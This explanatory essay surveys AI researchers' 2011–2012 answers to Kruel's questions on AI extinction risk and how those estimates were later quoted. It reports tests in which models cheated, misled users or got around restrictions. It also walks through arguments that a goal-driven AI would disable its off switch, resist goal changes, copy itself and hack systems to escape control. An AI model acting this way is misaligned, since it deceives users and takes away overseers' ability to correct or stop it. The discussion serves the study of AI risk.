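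Three years later, Sam Shead profiled Legg for *Business Insider*. The summary in NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* includes Kruel's question, with its odd definitions, and the start of Legg's reply. It ends at "within a million years", just before the sentence with the numbers, so readers learn that Legg distinguished between the near and the distant future but not what he thought about either.

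People who collect experts' views on AI risk, by contrast, kept the numbers. The most careful version is in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a list on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It includes the question, the definition of "negative", the one-year condition and Legg's remark that nobody had a good estimate. It omits his opening words about definitions and about eventual extinction, but this does little harm because his range was never about eventual extinction.

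They also gave Legg his current title, chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, next to the date 2011, though he didn't hold that post until 2023. Just above him they quoted Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the same company, who in 2023 put her own chance of dying from AI before 2100 at around 20 percent. The two figures look like entries in the same survey, but they aren't comparable, because Krakovna was estimating the risk of her own death over most of a century and Legg the risk of everyone's death within a year.

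The shortest version of Legg's answer appears in collections of "p(doom)" figures. Axios explained p(doom) as a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. That category is broader than extinction. One widely read online table lists Legg's figure as "c. 5–50%", which replaces his "maybe" with "circa" and omits the one-year condition, the reference to badly done AI and his "I don't know".

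Legg gave his estimate in the 2011 interview, but the table dates it 23 May 2025, the day an editor looked the interview up. He was describing a machine he could only imagine, a year before the ImageNet result. A reader who compares his entry with, say, that of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (5 to 50 percent, October 2026) would reasonably but wrongly think that both men were describing the AI of the mid-2020s.

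### His statements since 2011

When Google bought DeepMind, a LessWrong user asked Legg for a follow-up interview, planning to begin with whether his opinion about the risks had changed since 2011. Legg replied that DeepMind's people weren't doing any media at the time. But DeepMind's founders had asked Google to set up an ethics board as part of the sale. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, told its supporters that Legg took AI risks "quite seriously" and was far from the only person at DeepMind who did.

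Legg later led DeepMind's safety work, which by early 2017 included research on a "big red button", a way for people to interrupt a misbehaving machine. He told TIME that he would talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong, to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, then the company's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

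In May 2023 Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The comparison with pandemics is close to his 2011 ranking. But the statement gives no probability, so people with estimates as far apart as 1 and 50 percent could sign it.

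The closest Legg came to giving a new number was that September, when he told TIME there was a 70 percent chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. "I have a feeling this is doable," he said. He argued that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers had foreseen, such as getting AI to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not updated their views.

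Legg's 70 percent chance of a solution by 2028 implies a risk of extinction of at most 30 percent, which is inside his old range. The risk would be that high only if, in every case where 2028 passed without a solution, sufficiently powerful AI arrived before one was found and killed everyone. Legg gave even odds on human-level AI by 2028, and a failure to solve the problem might not kill everyone. The interview suggests that he had become more hopeful about safety research than he was in 2011, when he called abstract analysis of the subject shaky, but it's unclear from the interview whether his estimate of extinction had changed, or by how much.

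One of Legg's colleagues has also been wary of giving numbers. In August 2026 Ibrahim, by then Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that "anything beyond that is just me guessing".

A month later Legg became one of three directors of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. He wrote its launch essay with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the three named cyberattacks and biological threats as current concerns, along with a possible "loss of control in future self-improving systems". Loss of control is recognizably the concern Kruel had emailed Legg about.

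Legg also told the *Financial Times* that week that AI's capabilities must not outrun its safety controls. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just proposed slowing, but not pausing, the release of the most advanced models, and Legg called the idea "worth considering". A Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), adds that he thought a broader public debate was now necessary because people had begun to take powerful general AI seriously, the cultural change he had been waiting for in 2011.

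The arms race Legg feared looks different from his description. Companies compete openly, and their leaders talk about the danger in newspapers. But competition seems to be weakening some precautions. Two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, argued in one of the institute's first essays that commercial pressure could give companies less reason to keep their models' reasoning readable, and that regulation might help. Legg is the institute's managing editor, although its essays represent their authors' views rather than Google's.

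Legg does not appear to have publicly repeated or revised his estimate of 5 to 50 percent. In 2011, 2023 and September 2026, by contrast, he reaffirmed his forecast of when AGI will arrive. He may still hold the extinction estimate, he may have changed his mind, or he may still think nobody has a good estimate.

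## Why most answers were near zero

Of the 28 people whose replies Kruel posted on LessWrong, about 17 thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction, though many said so in words rather than numbers. The table lists 16 of them, all except Carrier, with the main reason each person gave somewhere in the interview.

| Person | Chance of extinction from AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." | Machines have no ambitions unless people build them in |
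| Monica Anderson | 0.00% | People can always unplug an AI |
| Michael Littman | "Epsilon" | Intelligence grows through slow experiment in the world |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% this century | None |
| Tim Finin | 0.001 | None |
| Brandon Rohrer | Below 1% | None |
| Peter Gacs | "Near 1%" | Some people would survive |
| Paul Cohen | "Near zero" | General AI is far off, and people will ruin themselves first |
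| Stan Franklin | "Tiny" | "Current evidence" |
| Hector Levesque | "Low" | Other dangers are greater |
| Peter Bentley | AI takeover "extremely unlikely" | Only stupid AI is dangerous |
| David Plaisted | Other disasters more likely | People will take safeguards |
| John Tromp | Not in his lifetime | Computers will stay specialized |
| Laurent Orseau | "Pretty low" | People will prepare, if they take the risk seriously |
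| J. Storrs Hall | "Unlikely but not inconceivable" | It would take a military doomsday device |
| William Uther | Machines running amok not "very likely" | AI is a tool, and tools can have off switches |

The near-zero answers differ more than they appear to. Finin wrote 0.001 without a percent sign, so he presumably meant 1 in 1,000, which is ten times Nilsson's figure. One LessWrong reader objected that not even creationism deserved a probability as low as Anderson's 0.00%. Another replied that she had presumably rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent, so her estimate could be anything below 0.005%.

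Hayes answered exactly zero. If P(A) = 0, Bayes' theorem gives P(A | E) = P(E | A) × 0 / P(E) = 0 for any possible evidence E, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who really held that view. He was probably expressing contempt rather than estimating a probability. Rohrer called his own answers "wild-ass guesses".

A low probability of extinction can still matter a great deal. Franklin told XiXiDu that the loss from extinction would be so great "that the expectation is really difficult to estimate". The expectation is the probability multiplied by the loss, so with 7 billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everyone means 7 million expected deaths. Nilsson gave one of the lowest figures in the series, yet he called LessWrong's goals "extremely important". He wanted a little more spending on safety immediately, rising to "vastly" more as AGI came closer.

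Some replies were neither high nor low. The third group post, with Cohen, Hall, Uther, Wang and the Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy, contains no high number, but Wang's reply was not low either. He wrote that AI, like all major scientific results, "can lead to human extinction". He didn't think this was a reason to stop, since physics, chemistry and biology had all opened ways to kill everyone too, and he asked whether people would have been better off without fire. Bundy didn't answer the questions directly. He said such questions made him want to start with their hidden assumptions, and that he had often debated the worry in public with Kevin Warwick, the engineer who had popularized it.

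### The argument in five steps

The argument for extinction that most of these people were rejecting runs as follows:

1. Somebody builds human-level AI.
2. It becomes far more capable than people.
3. Its goals conflict with theirs.
4. People cannot stop it.
5. Everyone dies.

Kruel's email didn't set out the steps, so his respondents objected to whichever one seemed weakest to them. The probability of extinction by this route is the product of the probabilities of the five steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Five steps at 50 percent each give about 3 percent, and five at 90 percent each give about 59 percent. To reach Nilsson's 0.01 percent with five equally likely steps, each would have to be about 16 percent.

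So a person with moderate doubts about every step ends up at a few percent. Anyone whose estimate is much lower needs a strong objection to at least one step.

Nilsson's other answers imply that his low estimate came from the last three steps. He gave a 90 percent chance of AI that could do most human jobs by 2100, and a 90 percent chance that such a machine would become superhuman within five years. Multiplied together, these come to 81 percent, which leaves a combined probability of about 1 in 8,000 for the remaining steps. One LessWrong reader thought the figures were inconsistent. Another defended Nilsson by saying he had been thinking about machines that do jobs, and that the goal of a robot in an office-supply warehouse would be to fill orders for paperclips, not to maximize the number in existence. Nilsson may have had this in mind, but he didn't say.

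### Too far off to matter

Tromp expected computers to be good only at "well-defined and specialized tasks" for the rest of his life, which he put at about 40 more years. Plaisted had long wondered about Kruel's questions and was surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he wasn't worried himself because the problems of AI still seemed so difficult.

These are reasons to doubt that anybody will build the machine soon. But in most versions of his question, Kruel asked what would happen if somebody did, and these reasons don't answer that.

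Cohen wrote that sixty years of AI had taught researchers that "generality is hard, specialization is easy", and that human-level general reasoning was still "well beyond our grasp". But he was also "quite sure" that a machine able to read and understand what it read would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months. He therefore more or less accepted the second step, even though he rejected the first. He qualified his "near zero" with "from where I sit today", and expected people to wreck their universities, and then the planet, before anyone could build such a machine. It is unclear what he would have said about a world that already had one.

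Of all the reasons for a low answer, the belief that advanced AI was far off has held up worst. Programs can now read a text and reason about it, so anyone who relied on their inability to do so needs a different reason.

Levesque thought that other causes of extinction, such as climate problems and microbes, were so much more likely that anyone who survived them would find surviving AI "comparatively easy". This comparison is not a reason to think AI is safe. He also rated the chance of rapid self-improvement as "Good", so his answer didn't depend on AI staying at a human level.

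### Intelligence needs experiments

Littman objected to the second step. He doubted that intelligence could be "turbocharged by introspection, even superhuman introspection". He argued that a mind can think up possible solutions on its own but has to test them to learn which ones work, and that thinking faster doesn't speed up tests in the real world. He gave a 1 percent chance of massive superhuman intelligence within five years of human-level AI, since five years was at least "enough for some experimentation".

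One reader replied that a machine doesn't need to talk or have a humanlike mind to threaten humanity. "It just has to be good at physics and engineering." The reader argued that these subjects are easier to formalize than most of what people do, and that people are probably terrible at them. By the reader's reasoning, humans built a technological civilization almost as soon as they evolved the intelligence to do it, so there is no reason to think they are anywhere near the limit. The reader added that chess had once seemed to require human-level intelligence but didn't, and that destroying the world might not require it either.

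The reader's example was protein folding, working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The reader thought a machine that could do this could develop nanotechnology faster than people. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and as the reader expected, it was a narrow program with no humanlike mind. But Littman was right about the need for laboratory work, since AlphaFold learned from a huge number of structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and biologists still have to test what they design with it.

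Hall wrote that anyone with a human-level AI could make 20,000 copies and organize them like Google or Apple, so going beyond human ability was an economic problem rather than a technical one. But he also thought that a large part of scientific research is experiments and data gathering, which more intelligence wouldn't speed up much.

Uther asked why, if a laboratory of 50 researchers is smarter than one person, laboratories haven't designed ever smarter laboratories until they far surpassed everyone else. He added that perhaps they had, and that people were living in the middle of a "research lab singularity". But unlike Hall's AI, a laboratory can't copy its best scientist overnight.

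Littman's argument is still a good reason to doubt a sudden jump, but a much weaker reason to doubt the second step. If an AI needs twenty years of experiments to become far more capable than people, the experiments delay that outcome but don't prevent it. Littman's version of the extinction question had no deadline, so the delay should lower the answer only if people use the time to reduce the risk.

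Littman later put more weight on how far away AGI was. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him, he said that AGI was many breakthroughs away and that nobody could usefully work on superintelligence risk yet. He added by email that it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity, like energy, and extrapolate from a little of it to a lot. When the blogger asked him to suppose that existing techniques would be enough to reach AGI, Littman found this hard to imagine. He thought he probably still wouldn't count loss of control among the most urgent problems, but he wasn't sure.

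### Machines without ambitions

Hayes rejected the third step, that the machine's goals would conflict with people's. He saw no reason to expect a manufactured system to have any emotional stance toward people, friendly or unfriendly, or to want power, "unless we set out to construct such a thing". He compared a superintelligent question-answering system to an "unworldly boffin" who thinks about whatever people ask and has no desire to change the world. Uther similarly said that a human employee has their own goals and needs persuading, whereas an AI's intelligence would all be "working towards your goals without argument".

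Hayes was right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce ambition, but the people he was arguing against mostly agreed with him about emotions. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a critic of the skeptic Michael Shermer disputed that a superintelligence would need consciousness or emotions to be a threat. The usual argument is about machines that pursue the goals people gave them, without emotion.

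Its best-known early version comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The basic AI drives* that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. By "drives" he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that systems that seek goals will tend to model and improve themselves. Systems that improve themselves will tend to make their goals precise by turning them into a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. They will then tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

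Four years later, Bostrom (2012) turned this into two theses in *The superintelligent will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost anything.

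A machine that makes paperclips shows how this works. Suppose it always takes the action that it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It expects to run for a year, which is 8,760 hours, and it could spend the first hour disabling its off switch. Let p be the chance that somebody will otherwise switch it off at the start. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 8,760 × (1 − p) hours of production. If it disables the switch, it gets 8,759. Disabling the switch is better whenever

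8,759 > 8,760 × (1 − p), that is, whenever p > 1/8,760.

So a chance of about 0.01 percent that somebody will turn the machine off is enough, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. The calculation is the same for a machine that makes vaccines.

But this calculation only holds if the machine's goal covers the whole year. If the goal covers only the next hour, spending that hour on the switch leaves no time to pursue it. Hayes's boffin, who cares only about the question in front of him, has no reason to touch the switch. How much the machine discounts the future therefore matters, and one LessWrong reader complained that Omohundro's paper didn't mention it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists other exceptions, such as an AI with the goal of using as few resources as possible.

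Kruel himself found Omohundro unconvincing and called the paper "tautological". He said that if you assume a machine that maximizes a score, improves itself explosively and takes every goal to its logical extreme, you have already assumed the answer. This is a little unfair to Omohundro, who didn't simply assume such a machine but told a workshop in 2008 that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement. Still, Kruel was right to focus on this step, because the rest of the argument depends on it. A reader replied that companies would want such a machine if they could have it, with a goal like "maximize my company's profits". Kruel thought most researchers wanted tools instead, and he was more afraid of what malicious people would do with automated scientists.

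Another commenter thought that Nilsson was the only researcher in his group who seemed to know about the danger Omohundro had described, and that the others' answers were therefore uninformative. That explanation doesn't work for everyone. Wang and Franklin were two of the three editors of the volume that included Omohundro's paper, so they had every opportunity to read it, and Franklin still called the probability tiny.

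Hayes assumed that a machine would have ambitions only if an engineer put them there. This was reasonable in 2012, when people wrote most AI programs by hand. Developers now train models on data and rewards and then find out how they behave, so unwanted goals could arise without anyone setting out to build them. *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Nate Soares, discusses systems that people have "grown" rather than "crafted", and the alien drives that training might produce in them. Tests in 2025 and 2026 gave some support to this concern. Researchers repeatedly caught models cheating on tasks, misleading users or getting around restrictions when nobody had asked them to. But many of the tests were artificial, and a model that cheats on a coding exercise doesn't necessarily have any lasting ambition.

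The boffin was a possible design, but customers wanted something else, so developers have also turned question-answering systems into agents that use computers and carry out long tasks by themselves.

People still discuss a better version of Hayes's objection. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, talked about it in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She separated the reasons to doubt that superhuman systems will be strongly goal-directed from the reasons to doubt that their goals will be bad, and discussed whether deep learning systems are already fairly good at understanding what people intend. If a machine understands what people want and training makes it care, the conflict in the third step may never arise. In 2012, Korb similarly saw "every prospect" of building an AI that behaves reasonably toward people, if anybody could build one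 at all, and he wanted researchers to make sure they did it well.

Loosemore's objection was stranger, and concerned motives rather than capability. He gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be as good as people at science and engineering by 2020, and thought it nearly certain that such a machine could become vastly superhuman within five years, unless its makers had used "dumb techniques". But he believed that designs with unstable motives never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. If so, the machines that would fail step three never get past step two.

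Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't quite contradict Loosemore, because Bostrom was writing about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while Loosemore was writing about which ones people will manage to build. The large models trained since then are a harder problem for Loosemore. Nobody can prove what motives such a model has or that they will stay stable, yet these models have become good at mathematics, programming and much else. If unstable motives do limit general intelligence, the limit is much higher than he thought.

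### Pulling the plug

Anderson rejected the fourth step on the grounds that every intelligence must be fallible, because the world is complex and nobody has complete information about it. She argued that people can unplug a fallible AI sooner or later, and that ten people with pitchforks, helped by ten copies of last year's best AI, could always unplug this year's.

Uther also said an off switch wasn't hard to build in. He accepted that machines could kill, citing a malfunctioning robot cannon that already had, and he imagined an early user of fire who burned down most of his village. But he thought if anybody built a system to hunt down all humans, everyone else would destroy it quite quickly.

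Uther expected AI's problems to be more like "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop, than the film *The Terminator*. He found this less worrying because the machine wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. A reader agreed with the comparison but thought Uther hadn't considered how badly such a story could end. A writer in the Church Times used the same story to explain why the off switch may not help. An AI whose goal is to fill a cauldron will predict that the cauldron will probably end up less full if people rewrite that goal, so it has a reason to resist the change, just as the broom in Disney's *Fantasia* resists Mickey's axe.

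Orseau gave the best reply to Anderson, in the same group post. He thought an AI could gain more power than humanity without being more intelligent. It could travel at the speed of information, restore itself from backups and make copies. It could send emails in anyone's name and talk its way into secure systems, as human hackers do. People would find it very hard to jail or destroy, since they would first have to know which machines to unplug.

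Anderson's argument also requires last year's AI to be nearly as capable as this year's and to side with people. It's a good argument when both conditions hold, but it gets weaker as the capability gap between the two models grows, or if both picked up the same fault in training. AI companies now use models to watch other models, which is close to what she had in mind.

People also might not want to unplug the computers. Tromp saw little risk while computers only assisted the people in control, but thought the risk would grow as people let computers run industry, medicine and infrastructure. Gacs believed this was already happening, "day for day", because people who hand decisions to machines gain an advantage over those who don't. Almost forty years earlier, he had made up a parable in which the Soviet Union and the United States go to war and each government asks its computer what to do.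 The Soviet computer advises dropping the first bomb on the Kremlin, and the American one on the Pentagon. The Americans have enough common sense to refuse, but the Soviets obey. Because the advice was correct on both sides, the Soviets win, and the machines rule from then on.

Plaisted trusted people to worry enough to take safeguards, but he also told Kruel that awareness of the risks was "probably not as high as it should be", so he was counting on people to become more worried. Orseau stated the same condition explicitly. He wrote that if somebody built a human-level AI that day, people wouldn't be ready, and in their excitement they might let it drive a tank. He thought people would start to think hard about the consequences if researchers first showed the world a weaker version that was clearly going to improve.

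LessWrong readers disagreed about whether the experts' calm was reassuring. One called the low answers "great news" and said everyone should now be more confident of surviving the century. Another replied that people who deny a threat are less likely to prevent it. Both could be right. An expert's confidence is evidence of safety if it comes from knowledge of the machines, but somebody has to be worried enough to build safeguards. Plaisted's argument is therefore sound but limited, and it is more likely to hold if people don't believe it too firmly.

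Littman still trusts people to stay in control of AI. *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), an account of a podcast from the Canadian AI institute Amii, quotes him as saying, "Programs are not in charge, they're programs." By then he oversaw AI policy at Brown University as its first associate provost for AI. Other experts also doubt that AI threatens human existence. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), three of five experts answered no.

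### Survivors

Gacs accepted much of the argument but rejected its last step. He expected people to stop leading progress, but thought that once they were irrelevant, nobody would find it important to eradicate them completely. He put the probability of extinction near 1 percent and expected at least some humans to find ways to survive for a few more centuries.

Yudkowsky's well-known reply to this kind of argument is that an AI may neither hate nor love people and still have another use for their atoms. Gacs saw the difficulty himself, noting that species die out every day without anybody intending it. He still assumed that some people would survive, and killing everyone is harder than killing most people. A catastrophe that leaves a few thousand survivors is not extinction, so his answer of "1 percent" does not mean he thought the future would go well.

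### Danger from stupid machines

Bentley wrote that there was "no danger from clever AI", only from AI so stupid that it kills people by accident. He thought that if AI ever caused extinction, it would most likely be because people had relied too much on something too stupid for the job. He said that a pot plant was more likely to take over the world, and that he wished researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog.

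Bentley argued that a computer with any intelligence would be friendly, because humans are "the ultimate in killers" and only a very stupid computer would get in their way. That may be true while people can win the fight, but a machine that expected to win would not have this reason to be friendly. His argument against the third step therefore works only if the fourth step also fails, meaning people can stop the machine.

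Bundy made the case more carefully in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Communications of the ACM, February 2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI systems are brilliant in very narrow areas and useless everywhere else. IBM's Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but couldn't move the pieces on the board. He thought the danger was that people see a machine do one thing superbly and trust it with things it can't do, such as diagnosing a disease outside its range. He wanted AI systems to recognize their own limits and warn their users.

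A reader objected in a letter to Communications of the ACM that four famous systems were too small a sample, given deep learning's recent progress in vision and speech. That objection has held up better than the argument based on those systems, since general-purpose models now do many tasks that once each needed a separate program. These models are still much better at some tasks than at others, and Bundy's warning about misplaced trust applies to them too.

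However, the stupidity of machines is a poor reason to put the probability of extinction near zero. It removes the second step of the argument but creates another route to extinction that doesn't need that step. The LessWrong reader who said a narrow AI "could do just fine" at destroying the world was describing much the same danger as Bentley, from the opposite side of the debate. Hall's military doomsday device is another example, since it could kill everyone without being intelligent.

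Bundy, too, made an exception for weapons. He wrote that most errors by dumb machines threatened individuals rather than humanity, but that humanity would be at risk if people were foolish enough to let such a machine launch weapons of mass destruction. He thought they had come close in 1983, when Ronald Reagan proposed a system of satellites and lasers to shoot down Soviet missiles. The system would have had to act within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that it would probably start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. Missile early-warning systems had already raised false alarms over a moonrise and a flock of geese, and each time a person had called off the response.

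## High answers, and extinction by replacement

Donald Loveland gave the highest probability of extinction that Kruel published, 95 percent, but he wasn't expecting a catastrophe. He wrote that extinction would come "not just by bad AI, but just by generalized evolution." He thought AI would lead to superior artificial minds, and that people would then evolve into artificial life or give way to it, depending on how fast the change came. He expected this from AI of any kind, saying that in this sense "all AI is badly done AI", so his 95 percent applies to any world with advanced AI, however carefully people build it.

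Loveland also expected the change to be slow, giving even odds that full functional replacements for humans would take more than 100 years. This fits his view that people were safe from takeover this century. Among AI risks, he worried most about unemployment. He expected each recession to leave more people permanently out of work, until the American economy changed as radically as it had in the Great Depression, and he hoped democracy would survive. When Kruel asked him to compare existential risks, Loveland hoped humanity would last long enough "to evolve into, or be taken over by, another type of intelligence," but feared that something else would kill everyone first.

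Michael Dyer, who worked on getting computers to understand language, gave a probability of 100 percent to the "loss of human dominance" rather than to extinction. He reasoned that any civilization that doesn't destroy itself will eventually build synthetic versions of its own intelligence, because it needs them for space travel. He argued that living creatures are too well adapted to their own planet, and that other habitable planets will have nasty viruses. He wrote that if a flying saucer ever lands, the chances are 99.99 percent that something synthetic will step out.

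That may be right about the saucer, but robots aboard it would be little evidence of who runs the planet it came from. Humans have sent robots to Mars and still run the Earth. Dyer made a better argument in another answer. He thought people could shut down a robot factory as long as they controlled its energy and materials. The serious problem would be robots that could build new factories elsewhere and keep control of the resources. Their goals, including their own survival, would conflict with people's. He didn't think Isaac Asimov's fictional laws against harming humans would help, because robots that design their own successors would leave the laws out.

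Dyer gave no probability of extinction. He said people would avoid extinction only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". He thought the machines might settle humans on new planets, where people would thrive, but only because the machines wanted them to. Listing Dyer at 100 percent next to Loveland's 95 would therefore compare two different events.

### Schmidhuber and the Gödel machine

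In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber first answered that the chance of AI wiping people out was "Low for the next few months." He gave no figure for any longer period. But he rated the chance that an AI at or below human level could make itself massively superhuman within hours or days as "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's work seemed "to be almost there".

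The main example was Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He introduced it in *Gödel Machines* in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formulas can refer to themselves. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and whatever its makers know about its surroundings. The user supplies a goal as a utility function. Schmidhuber explained in *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's past and future, that a part of the program called the proof searcher then works through pairs of proofs and new programs. The machine switches to a new program when the searcher finds a proof that doing so will increase utility.

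Suppose the machine's job is to factor numbers, it has ten hours left, and it can factor 100 an hour. If it changes nothing, it will factor 1,000. A rewrite that takes an hour to install and doubles its speed would bring the total to 9 × 200 = 1,800. Before switching, the machine must also prove that it wouldn't do better by continuing to look for another rewrite. Schmidhuber could therefore call each rewrite globally optimal, because within the limits of what it can prove, the machine never accepts a small improvement that rules out a bigger one.

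The catch is the time it takes to find proofs. Schmidhuber suggested starting the machine off with an algorithm by Marcus Hutter, Legg's former supervisor, which solves any well-defined problem in a time of at most

(1 + ε) × (time of the fastest provably correct algorithm) + c.

Here ε can be as small as you like, and c is a constant that depends on the type of problem but not on the particular case, so it hardly matters for large enough cases. Schmidhuber concluded that the blueprint of a universal AI already existed, and that c was the only reason not to quit computer science research right away.

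One LessWrong reader pointed out that a brute-force search for the best program under a megabyte involves numbers like 2^1,000,000, which has about 300,000 digits and is so large that it makes no difference whether you count in seconds or ages of the universe. Carl Shulman replied that Schmidhuber knew all this and just liked to present his research "in its sexiest light". Daniel Burfoot said he sometimes used the word "Schmidhubristic" with other AI people. The optimality theorem gives no reason to expect a practical machine within decades, so Schmidhuber's claim that we were "almost there" depended on his hopes for scaling the idea down.

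The machine's proofs also don't show that it is safe. They show that a rewrite serves the goal, and the user can choose any goal. Schmidhuber recognized this, and when asked about provably friendly AI, he quoted one of his own papers, where he wrote that all attempts to make sure there would be only such AIs "seem doomed". He expected that once somebody posts working code for a self-improving AI, many users will give it many different goals, often in conflict with human ones. The laws of physics and the supply of resources will then determine which goals help their AIs multiply and dominate. As for which values are good, he said, "The survivors will define this in hindsight".

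Stan Franklin and Leo Pape objected that nobody can prove that a real machine is friendly. Schmidhuber's objection is stronger, because even a proof that one AI is friendly wouldn't stop other people from running a different one. His last step is weaker, because the fact that survivors will promote their own values doesn't make those values good. If an AI built to make paperclips outlasted everyone, that would show only that its goal had helped it survive.

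One reader agreed with the forecast but was "shocked" that Schmidhuber hadn't concluded that nobody should publish the recipe. Another noticed a tension between his answers. If an AI can become massively superhuman in hours, the first one should take over before the others get started, so the competition he described would never happen. A later commenter replied that the world is big and that an AI without a body might run into many practical problems. Schmidhuber's competition could therefore happen only if growth were slower than he predicted or several machines started at nearly the same time.

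He said little else about the danger. He told Kruel that some AI researchers were interested in the risks but most didn't think them relevant yet, and he guessed that AI was less predictable than other existential risks.

### Demski's five conditions and Burfoot's 40 percent

A few years before the interview, Abram Demski was searching for a logic that could serve as a foundation for reasoning, and he emailed Yudkowsky about it. Yudkowsky phoned him, explained the risk from AI and asked whether he would publish the correct logic if he found it. Demski said yes, so they couldn't work together. He later thought his answer had been closer to "clinging to normality" than to a careful evaluation. He tried to settle his doubts by estimating the risk, and concluded, "just barely," that he should keep working on AI.

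By the time Kruel asked, Demski's estimate had fallen to 0.1 percent. Demski said that AIs fitting Kruel's definition of "badly done" already existed and had done little harm, so he assumed Kruel meant a roughly human-level AI. He then took the scenario he found most plausible and multiplied the probabilities of its conditions.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI is autonomous, with long-term goals | 0.1 |
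| Nobody has socialized it | 0.1 |
| It finds spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 |
| Its goal implies human extinction | 0.5 |
| It has no equally capable peers | 0.1 |

The product is 0.00045, which he rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other scenarios. The first published version mistakenly included an extra factor of 0.1, which made the result ten times smaller until a reader caught the error.

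These conditions aren't independent. Demski suggested that an AI with many peers is more likely to be socialized, so one without peers is less likely to be. If the chance that a solitary AI is unsocialized were 50 percent instead of 10, the product would be 0.00225, five times higher. Demski also distrusted the method. He had kept multiplying in factors that might reduce the risk until it was small, and he wondered whether he had found so many because he was looking for them.

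Demski and Schmidhuber both imagined a world full of AIs with different goals, but they drew opposite conclusions. Demski thought that five years after the first human-level system appeared, versions of it would be working in many places and cooperating more with people than with each other. He thought having many AIs would make people safer, because no single AI could ignore everyone else. Schmidhuber expected the AIs to compete until the goals best at spreading won. Demski's version is more plausible while people still control most of the resources and AIs need their help, and less plausible if the AIs can soon do without them.

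Burfoot gave an estimate of 40 percent, 400 times Demski's, when Kruel questioned him in the comments under Schmidhuber's interview. He told Kruel that an unfriendly AI was highly unlikely to be "actively malicious", but otherwise didn't explain the number. He thought a rapid jump in intelligence was unlikely. He gave a human-level AI on a supercomputer a 0.1 percent chance of becoming superhuman within days and 3 percent within years, because he thought human capability also depends on things like culture, eyesight and dexterous hands. If the same odds hold for badly done AI, such jumps would account for at most 3 of his 40 percentage points, even if every one of them killed everyone.

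He wasn't especially worried, either. His 40 percent was conditional on somebody having built a badly done AI, and he gave only even odds of human-level AI by 2150. He thought nuclear war and economic collapse were much bigger threats to his own goals. He also gave future generations less weight than was usual on LessWrong. A risk that might kill everyone concerned him about 20 times as much as one that might kill a tenth of humanity. Since extinction would kill ten times as many people, the loss of all future generations only doubled his concern.

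### Extinction, replacement and loss of control

When Kruel's respondents wrote about the end of human rule, they had at least four outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | What happens | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Violent extinction | Machines kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect | Legg's superintelligence that decides to get rid of people |
| Voluntary transition | People choose to turn themselves into something else, until no *Homo sapiens* are left | Carrier, at 90 percent or more |
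| Gradual replacement | Machines take over more and more of what people do, and humans die out without a massacre | The slower version of Loveland's forecast |
| Loss of control with survivors | Machines run the world, and some people live on in it | Dyer's robot masters; Gacs, who put extinction near 1 percent |

If extinction only means that no *Homo sapiens* are left, it includes a transition that everybody wanted and excludes a future in which the only survivors are a few thousand prisoners. The choice of event can change the probability a great deal. In AI Impacts' later *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous professor on the alignment team of a major AI lab put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 25 percent, and the chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then at 85 percent. Kruel's question would have captured only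 the first figure. If extinction counts as disempowerment, it would have missed a 60 percent chance that people survive but never regain control.

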